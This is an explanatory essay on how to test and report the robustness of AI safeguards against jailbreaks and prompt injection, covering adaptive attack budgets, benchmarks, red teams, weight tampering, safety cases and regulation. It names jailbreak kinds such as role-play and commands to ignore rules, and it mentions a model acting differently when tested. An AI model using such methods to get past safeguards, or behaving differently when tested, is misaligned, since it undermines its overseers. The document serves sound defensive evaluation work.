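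Next, testers tune each attack to the defence. With access to the complete system, they change any part of the attack that the defence has made ineffective. Otherwise, they measure only how well the defence resists attacks built for other defences.

Comparing the attacks with one another can reveal a badly tuned one. On image classifiers, a many-step attack should beat a single-step one, and an attack that uses the gradient should beat one that doesn't. Random guessing should not find successful attacks that a search missed. If the supposedly weaker attack does better, Carlini and colleagues take it as a sign that the stronger one is faulty or that the defence masks the gradient. The gradient comparison is less informative for language models, because gradient attacks on text are unreliable even without a defence.

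The attacks should also differ in method. Two well-known image attacks are identical except for a random first step, so running both adds almost nothing. When methods do differ, each may succeed on different targets, and testers need to combine the results target by target. Let s(a, x) be 1 if attack a succeeds on target x and 0 if it fails. An attacker who can try every method succeeds on

mean over x of [max over a of s(a, x)]

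Reporting only the most successful single attack gives the smaller number

max over a of [mean over x of s(a, x)]

Suppose two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 requests, with 10 requests in common. Either attack alone has a 40% success rate, but someone who tries both gets answers to 70% of the requests. Reporting the combined figure also avoids misleading comparisons between a defence tested against a strong attack and one tested against a weak attack.

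### Raising the budget until success levels off

Testers then increase each attack's budget until its success rate stops rising. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this by doubling the number of search steps. If the success rate goes up, the original number was too small. For example, the attack that Chen and colleagues ran against a filtered Llama-3-8B did better with 500 steps than with 100, so it had not levelled off at 100.

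The number of steps an attack needs varies too much to set a fixed rule for testing. With full access to an image classifier, an attack often needs fewer than 1,000 steps, but researchers have found cases that needed a million. Attackers who can only send queries may need more than 100,000.

Publishing the whole curve is better than publishing its endpoint. In the next table, which uses invented figures, an automated search attacks two defences.

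| Queries per target | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 12% | 21% | 33% | 41% | 44% | 44% |
| Defence B | 2% | 4% | 9% | 20% | 38% | 61% |

A tester who stopped at 400 queries would choose B, which is the right choice if attackers can't make more than 1,600 queries but the wrong one if they can make 3,200. The search against B also hasn't levelled off, so 61% is only a lower limit on what it can achieve. Readers can assess realistic attackers by checking the curve at the number of queries those attackers could make, and the strongest attacker by looking at where the curve ends.

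When an attack's success rate levels off, that attack has stopped improving, but other attacks may still get past the defence. For example, a gradient attack's success rate can level off at 0% against a defence that masks gradients.

For images, testers can detect this by varying the limit on how much an attack may change the picture. The attack's success rate should never fall as the limit grows, and it has to reach 100% eventually, because an attacker who may change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any picture into the same plain grey. If an attack with no limit still fails on some images, Carlini and colleagues conclude that the testers have applied it incorrectly. Text has no equivalent limit, so testers of language models depend more on running the attack against the undefended system and on trying different methods.

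### Attackers, configurations and testers from outside the design process

Developers normally improve a defence by finding which attacks get through and blocking them. After enough rounds, the known attacks fail, and the test result no longer shows how the defence would handle a new one. Testers should therefore set some attackers aside during development. Once the result of an attack has led to a change in the defence, neither that attack nor a reworded version of it counts as unseen.

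In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept an attack hidden from everyone on their team except the members from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. This is a good way to prevent accidental tuning, although a hidden attack is still a stand-in for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Testers also need to repeat the attacks in different configurations, starting with the one that users will get. Otherwise the result may describe a system that nobody uses. Four attackers, five system prompts, three temperatures and two levels of compression already make 120 combinations, so a reasonable compromise is to run the less demanding attacks on all of them and the more demanding ones on the deployed configuration and a few others that looked weak. This can miss some weaknesses, because the system prompts that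 help one attack don't necessarily help another. Testers should also retune the attacks for each configuration, or they will measure only how well attacks tuned for one configuration work on another.

The last step is to bring in outside testers. A team that has spent months on a defence has reason to hope it works, so when an attack fails, the team may not look hard for mistakes in the attack. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-testing earlier defences for every ten proposing new ones.

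Outside testers can do much more if developers publish their code and the exact trained model. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Rando and colleagues add that developers can update commercial models without notice, so outside testers may not know whether they are attacking the version the developers tested.

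Following all of these steps doesn't guarantee a sound test. Carlini and colleagues note that a useless defence could pass every item on their own checklist, and that some of the strongest defences don't meet them all.

### What a shared benchmark adds

Building a good test is expensive, and results from different tests are hard to compare. A shared benchmark helps with both problems by applying the same attacks and scoring to many systems. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe one from MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI. They tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Each model received every request both in plain form and inside jailbreaks, which allowed them to calculate

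resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. For the three models with at most 31 billion parameters, the average gap was about 21 points. Results also varied by type of jailbreak. Role-play and templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding tricks, direct commands to ignore the rules and small alterations to the text.

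Requests about violent crime drew the fewest unsafe replies in plain form, at 1.56%, but the rate rose to 16.67% under attack. For sexual content, the rate fell from 20.31% in plain form to 17.67% under attack. The rates under attack for all 11 kinds of harm lay between 14.78% and 22.66%, so a model's refusal rate on plain requests is a poor guide to how it will respond to disguised ones.

Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't tell whether those models recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or gave disguised replies that the judge couldn't read.

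MLCommons keeps the attacks secret so that developers can't train against them. It tuned each attack's settings on about 15 separate requests and three models. One of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, was also among the eight in the benchmark, and the researchers had used it to generate one of the attacks, so the gap measured for Qwen2.5-7B may be too large. Maple and colleagues found the overlap after running the test and plan to check for it automatically in the next version.

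The main weakness of a standard test is that its attacks don't adapt to the system under test. The benchmark uses known jailbreaks in single messages, so it covers casual attackers better than persistent ones.

Scoring is another weakness. On 859 replies labelled by people, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark replies even if all of them were safe. It flagged only 18.65% under attack, so the rates can't hold for the benchmark and nobody can use them to correct the published results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise, but they consider the judge stable enough to compare systems. Those comparisons are also uncertain if the judge makes more mistakes on some models' replies than on others'.

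### Attackers who practise on a different model

Someone attacking a hosted system often has to develop the attack on a substitute model. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, studied how well such attacks carry over between image classifiers. They varied the source of the training data, the model's architecture, and how evenly the examples were divided among the categories. Many earlier experiments had given the attacker and the defender the same conditions on all three. Alecci and colleagues found that mismatches noticeably weakened the attacks.

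*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the method to detectors of fake images and keeps the balance fixed. This leaves four cases, because the attacker can match the defender's data, architecture, both or neither. Testing only the case where neither matches can make a defence look strong when the attacker just had a poor substitute model. A test of the fully matched case alone gives a more cautious result, but it doesn't show how much protection comes from the attacker not knowing the defender's data or architecture.

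A later extension of this work tests adversarial training against 13 attack algorithms on three image tasks, in more than 130,000 evaluations. Such tests are large because they pair every attacker's model with every defender's model. In the original set-up, two datasets, four levels of balance and three architectures give 24 training conditions for each task, and therefore 576 pairings for each attack.

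Testing with a varied population of models can show whether a defence works only against one kind of substitute. But researchers have to train all those models, which is feasible for small image classifiers but far too expensive for the largest language models. Averaging over the population also weights every pairing equally, even if some are rare among real attackers.

### Expert humans and bounties

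Nasr and colleagues consider people the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence. Many successful attacks on language models use invented characters, long conversations or social pressure, which Rando and colleagues say are hard for automated methods to optimise. Skilled people can also notice when a test is badly designed.

Human testers are expensive and differ greatly in ability. Their work is also hard to repeat after an update, because the same testers will have learned from their first attempt. The success rate depends partly on who takes part, as it did in the contest that drew more than 500 people. Testers should therefore record how many hours each person spent and how many attempts they made.

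A bounty, which pays for each working attack, can attract people the developer would not have thought to hire. It is good for finding out whether an attack exists but poor for measuring how often attacks succeed, because people usually report only their successes. An unclaimed bounty is also hard to interpret, because it might mean that many experts failed, that few people tried, or that someone found an attack but had more to gain by not reporting it.

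### Changing the weights as a stress test

Che and colleagues suggest giving testers of language models more power than the expected attacker has, much as engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load. Even if the model's users will only ever send text, testers would change its weights or internal activations, in the hope of revealing weaknesses that nobody has yet found a prompt to exploit.

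They used eight methods to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved eight versions from each. Adding a published TAR model brought the total to 65. They then attacked each model with five methods that change only the input and six that tamper with the model. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly by the best version from each of five removal methods. The original model scored 70%, and guessing gives 25%.

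| Method for removing knowledge | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

TAR's result is less impressive than it looks, because the model struggled to write fluently.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack, using at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. It also matched or beat the hidden attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 models. The fine-tuning estimate therefore usually overstates what prompts can achieve, but the five exceptions show that it isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

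Tampering results can also greatly overstate a model's vulnerability to input attacks. For representation rerouting, tampering raised the score by 40 points, while the best input attack raised it by only 2. The ranking of defences also changes with the type of attack. RMU did worse than representation rerouting against input attacks but better against tampering, so a developer who wants the hosted model that best resists prompt attacks can't simply choose the one that best resists fine-tuning.

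Tampering took less computation than the best input attacks, but it requires access to the weights, which outside testers often don't have. The evidence is also limited because all 65 models come from one small model and eight methods. In a separate experiment with nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply, fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks. Che and colleagues found no clear evidence that success at tampering predicted success with prompts, though nine models are too few to rule out a link.

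### What a proof adds

A test shows only that the true failure rate is at least a certain level. For some image classifiers, researchers can also prove that no small change to a given image will fool the model. These proofs, known as certified bounds, put an upper limit on the failure rate. If attacks fool a classifier on 40% of test images, and proofs cover a different 35%, then between 40% and 65% of the images are vulnerable. Better attacks or proofs can narrow this range.

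Carlini and colleagues explain that developers usually have to design the network around these proofs, and that checking an arbitrary network of even modest size often takes too much computation. In 2019, the best defences without proofs also appeared far more robust in tests than those with proofs.

Rando and colleagues see little hope of similar guarantees for language models, because harm has no formal definition and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write. A developer might still prove a narrower guarantee, such as that changing three words never changes a filter's decision, but this wouldn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request and keeps its meaning.

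### Combining the results

Suppose a company tests a chatbot in two configurations against three kinds of attacker, checks the scoring by hand, and estimates how many attempts each kind will make once the chatbot is deployed. The figures are invented, and each success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

| Attacker | Default configuration | Deployed configuration | Share of attempts in use |
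|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| Automated search | 30% | 42% | 4% |
| Expert humans | 55% | 60% | 1% |

The company could publish any of four numbers.

The reported attack success rate might be 1%, which would be evidence that a particular list of old attacks rarely works on the default system. The test is also easy to repeat after each update, so the company could treat a sudden rise as a sign that something had gone wrong. But the figure would not measure how well the defence works against the other attackers or in the deployed system.

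The six results average 32%, but this figure doesn't correspond to any actual attacker or deployment, because it assumes that expert attacks on the default configuration are as common as replayed attacks on the deployed one. The company could lower the average to about 25% without making the chatbot any safer, by adding another list of old attacks with the same results as the first.

The worst result is a 60% success rate for skilled people attacking the deployed system. This is the relevant number for anyone worried about a single catastrophic answer, but it is only the highest rate the company measured. Better experts or an untested configuration could push it higher.

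Weighting the deployed results by the share of attempts gives

0.95 × 4% + 0.04 × 42% + 0.01 × 60% = 6.1%

This average is the best estimate of the proportion of attacks that will succeed in use, if the assumed shares of attempts are right. The shares are hard to check because a company's records are least likely to include attacks that nobody noticed. If searches made up 10% of attempts and experts 5%, the average would be 10.6%.

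The weighted average also counts every success as equally harmful. Experts make 1% of the attempts in this example but achieve about 10% of the successes. If each of their successes did 100 times as much damage as anyone else's, they would cause about 92% of the harm.

The shares and the success rates can also change together. If one expert published an attack and the people who now replay old prompts began using it with 60% success, the weighted average would rise from 6.1% to 59%. Even though the company had changed nothing, the estimate for realistic attackers would nearly equal the worst case.

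## What may a developer claim from a robustness test?

A hypothetical company tests its new filter by sending 500 published jailbreak prompts to its assistant, once each. A judge model marks five of the replies as harmful, and the company announces that the filter "blocks 99% of attacks". The arithmetic is right, but customers will take "attacks" to mean anything someone might try, and the company tested only one list of old prompts.

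Suppose the company runs more tests and replaces the slogan with this:

> In March we tested version 4.2 of our assistant with filter 1.3 and the standard system prompt. It gave harmful answers to 5 of 500 published jailbreak prompts, sent once each (1%, 95% confidence interval 0.3% to 2.3%). An automated search with 1,000 queries per request got harmful answers to 62 of 200 requests (31%, interval 25% to 38%). Two of four outside experts, who knew how the filter works and had 40 hours each, found a method that worked on most of the 200 requests. Two people read every reply that the judge flagged and a random sample of those it passed. Protection is weaker in long conversations, and we have tested only English text. We will test again before we change the model, filter, system prompt or tools, and whenever we learn of a new attack that works.

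The new wording names the model, the filter and the system prompt because the company tested them together. The model may have refused many of the 495 unsuccessful prompts by itself, so the test didn't show that the filter blocked them.

Instead of referring only to "attacks", the company now specifies three kinds of attacker, each with a budget. It reports the results for each kind separately because an average would depend on how many of each it happened to include. It also gives counts, so readers can see that the 1% is a share of attempts and the 31% is a share of requests.

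The confidence intervals show only how much the results might change with other prompts or requests of the same kind, not how well a different attacker would do. The experts' result has no percentage because four people are too few to support one.

Readers learn from the sentence about scoring that people checked for both harmful replies the judge had missed and false alarms. Knowing the weakness and which languages were untested helps customers decide where to add protection. A Spanish-speaking customer, for example, learns that the company has no evidence about how well the defence works in Spanish.

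If an advertisement has no room for all this, the company can still write that its assistant answered 1% of published jailbreak prompts and 31% of requests under an automated search, and link to the rest.

### When to test again

The claim's last sentence limits how long the claim holds. A result can also become outdated if the company changes the model's sampling settings or compression, or adds a feature such as customer fine-tuning. Events outside the company can have the same effect, such as someone publishing a working attack. If the company corrects only its judge, it can re-score the stored replies without attacking the system again.

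A company that edits its system prompt every week can't hire outside experts to test each edit. It could rerun the cheap tests after every edit, and repeat the expensive ones when the model or filter changes or when the results of a cheap test get clearly worse. This approach could miss an edit that helps only skilled attackers, so the company also needs to run the expensive tests at fixed intervals.

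OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes two kinds of testing for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. Regression tests check whether jailbreaks from earlier rounds still work, and new rounds use OpenAI's latest automated attackers.

### From a success rate to a claim about risk

Even a well-worded success rate doesn't measure how much harm to expect. A developer can try to close this gap with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability from arguments that safeguards keep people from misusing an ability it has. Robustness tests are relevant to the second kind of argument.

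The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps for supporting a claim about misuse safeguards. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, collects evidence, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and judges whether everything together justifies the claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to a hypothetical company whose assistant could help people cause large-scale harm.

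The company wants to show that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, which it could measure in deaths or money. Experts first argue that the assistant could add this much risk in only one way, by helping novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) with one kind of attack. If the experts have overlooked skilled teams or another route to harm, the rest of the argument doesn't cover them.

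The experts then write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered. The company pays a red team to try to get past its safeguards and obtain the answers. It records how many hours each member spends and how many requests the assistant answers, and scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards).

The company doesn't enforce account bans in this test because constant bans would interrupt the red team and make the results erratic. Instead, it tells members when it would have banned them and adds hours to their total. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods the team can't use.

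The next step turns hours into risk:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, f(t) is the distribution of the time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The company calculates R with no assistant and again with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

Safeguards reduce this risk by using up the novice's time. If a novice with an unprotected assistant makes Q requests per week, r requests take r/Q weeks. With safeguards, the same r requests take another E(r) weeks of evasion, which the company estimates from the red team's hours:

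p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In an invented example, novices make 20 attempts a year, spend 12 weeks on each, and cause $1 billion of damage each time they succeed. Without an AI assistant, 0.5% of attempts succeed, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. An unprotected assistant would raise the success rate to 5% and the expected damage to $1 billion a year. If safeguards make novices spend two weeks on evasion for every week of useful work, they get only 4 weeks of useful work out of 12. Suppose 4 weeks with an unprotected assistant gives a 1% chance of success. The expected damage with the protected assistant is then $200 million a year, so it adds $100 million a year, compared with $900 million for the unprotected one.

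But suppose someone shares a good jailbreak, and evasion takes only half a week for every week of work. Novices now make 8 weeks of progress. If that gives them a 3% chance of success, the assistant adds $500 million a year, five times the company's estimate.

### Where proxies enter the argument

This safety case uses several proxies, including the hours the red team spent, and each supports a claim about real misuse only if a further assumption holds.

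| Proxy | What it represents | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Requests written by experts | What novices would ask | The requests cover the whole route to harm |
| Paid red team | Novices who intend harm | Its members are more skilled, at least as well resourced and well paid for success |
| Safeguards in the test | Safeguards in the product | The product's safeguards are at least as strong |
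| Hours added for bans | Real account bans | New accounts are as hard to get as the separate team found |
| Model's behaviour in the test | Its behaviour in use | The model doesn't act differently when tested |
| Simulated collapse of the safeguards | A powerful new jailbreak | The company notices and responds in time |

The third assumption is doubtful in the example itself. During the test, the company fixes newly found weaknesses after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, but in the product it does so only every 24 hours. This makes the safeguards stronger in the test than in use. Clymer and colleagues still call the change conservative, because their experts judge that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day. If the experts are wrong, a novice with a working jailbreak could collect dozens of answers before the next fix, while a red-team member would have to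 find a new jailbreak after three.

The argument also depends on what the company does after release. The red team keeps working, searches the internet for new jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the limit, the company has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. The result would be different for an attack that takes days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. A company that has published its model's weights can't restrict access, so it can't use this part of the argument.

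Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. For several claims, the only evidence they list is expert assessment. Using pessimistic values for every uncertain input would help, but they warn that this could also raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Unlike a bare success rate, though, their calculation lets a critic see which assumption to challenge and work out how much it matters.

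### How OpenAI and Anthropic report their tests

AI companies publish most of their safeguard results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers four main tests of robustness.

| Test | Attacker | Budget | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | Fixed prompts that attacker models wrote to beat earlier GPT models | One set of prompts | OpenAI | High refusal rates |
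| Jailbreaks over several turns | Adaptive attackers based on internal red-teaming | Varies; one success counts as a failure of the defence | OpenAI | Better than earlier models |
| Prompt injection | GPT-Red, an automated attacker | Average per query | OpenAI | 99.79% resisted |
| Prompt injection | 1,810 selected attacks | 15 attempts per scenario | Gray Swan, a security company | 8.5% average chance that at least one attempt succeeds |

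OpenAI ran both jailbreak tests without the filters that protect the product, and it says the tests measure only one layer of protection. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which guards against testing the model only on the kinds of attack it was trained on.

The comparison with older models is less informative. OpenAI points out that those models' low scores are expected, since the attackers wrote the prompts to beat them. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attackers also wrote those prompts to beat older models, part of the difference comes from the choice of prompts.

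The two prompt injection results show how much the wording of a claim matters, since "resists 99.79% of attacks" and "fails in 8.5% of scenarios" both describe Astra. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one in fifteen attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. Gray Swan also used different attacks and tested a version with safeguards on.

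OpenAI concludes that Astra is its most robust frontier model, and its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The tests support the claim that Astra is more robust than earlier models against these attacks. The release decision also relied on an internal report that OpenAI published only in summary. For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer because it expects an attacker to need repeated help, so it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow the attacker down. This is the same reasoning as in the safety case, and measuring the success rate per request can't test it.

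Anthropic has put more emphasis on repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's for GPT-5 and noted that Anthropic reported success rates from 200-attempt campaigns by an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, an unofficial article on the next model, Opus 4.6, gives figures for prompt injection in coding tasks without additional safeguards. In standard mode, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 17.5% with 200. If every task had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, the 200-attempt rate would have been about 75%, so the weakness was probably concentrated in a few tasks. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded, even with 200 attempts.

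Readers can't use these figures to rank Anthropic's models against Astra, because the companies used different attacks, tasks and budgets. Even for one model, the result depends on the product it is tested in. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its own website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. A business that builds on the API would overestimate its protection if it relied on the website's results.

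### What the law requires

The law firm Cooley writes in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois also requires outside verification. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

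The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its strictest rules to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved, which they can do in a system card.

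An independent auditor must check every year whether the developer complied with these duties. The law doesn't prescribe an attacker, a budget or a maximum success rate, so a developer whose framework promised only to replay old jailbreaks might pass the audit. But the same section of the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A claim like "blocks 99% of attacks" could therefore be a legal problem if it concerned bioweapons. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

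The law also requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but the developer defines "substantially" in its own framework. A new filter or system prompt may not qualify, and the reporting duty doesn't explicitly cover newly discovered attacks. Developers who want their claims to stay accurate will have to re-test more often than the law requires.

### How much to disclose

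Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A working jailbreak is useful to anyone who reads it, and a detailed threat scenario can show an attacker which steps matter. OpenAI withholds its biological scenarios for this reason, though it has shown them to selected outsiders. techUK (2024) reports that the UK institute also keeps the details of its evaluation methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and doesn't intend its results to certify a system as safe.

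These reasons don't justify hiding the limits of a test. A developer can publish the type of attacker, the number of queries and the success rate without publishing the attacks themselves. If a general description of a defence would be enough to break it, the defence relies on the secrecy that Kerckhoffs warned against. Disclosing an unfixed weakness is harder to justify, so a short delay while the developer repairs it seems reasonable.

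Cost is a more serious objection for small companies, which may not be able to pay for months of expert attacks. They can make a narrower claim instead. A company that has only replayed 500 old prompts can report the results and say that it hasn't tested adaptive attackers. Some evidence can also be reused. Clymer and colleagues note that, for a given set of identity checks, a company needs to measure only once how people evade its bans.

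Outside evaluators can check what the public can't see. OpenAI has described an arrangement in which the UK institute attacks its safeguards against biological misuse continuously instead of once per release. The Illinois law gives auditors access to unredacted material, though they may have to read it on the developer's premises and without taking notes. The developer then publishes the audit report with redactions and has to explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself.

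Readers then have to trust the auditor. The Illinois law forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans payments that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again the next year.
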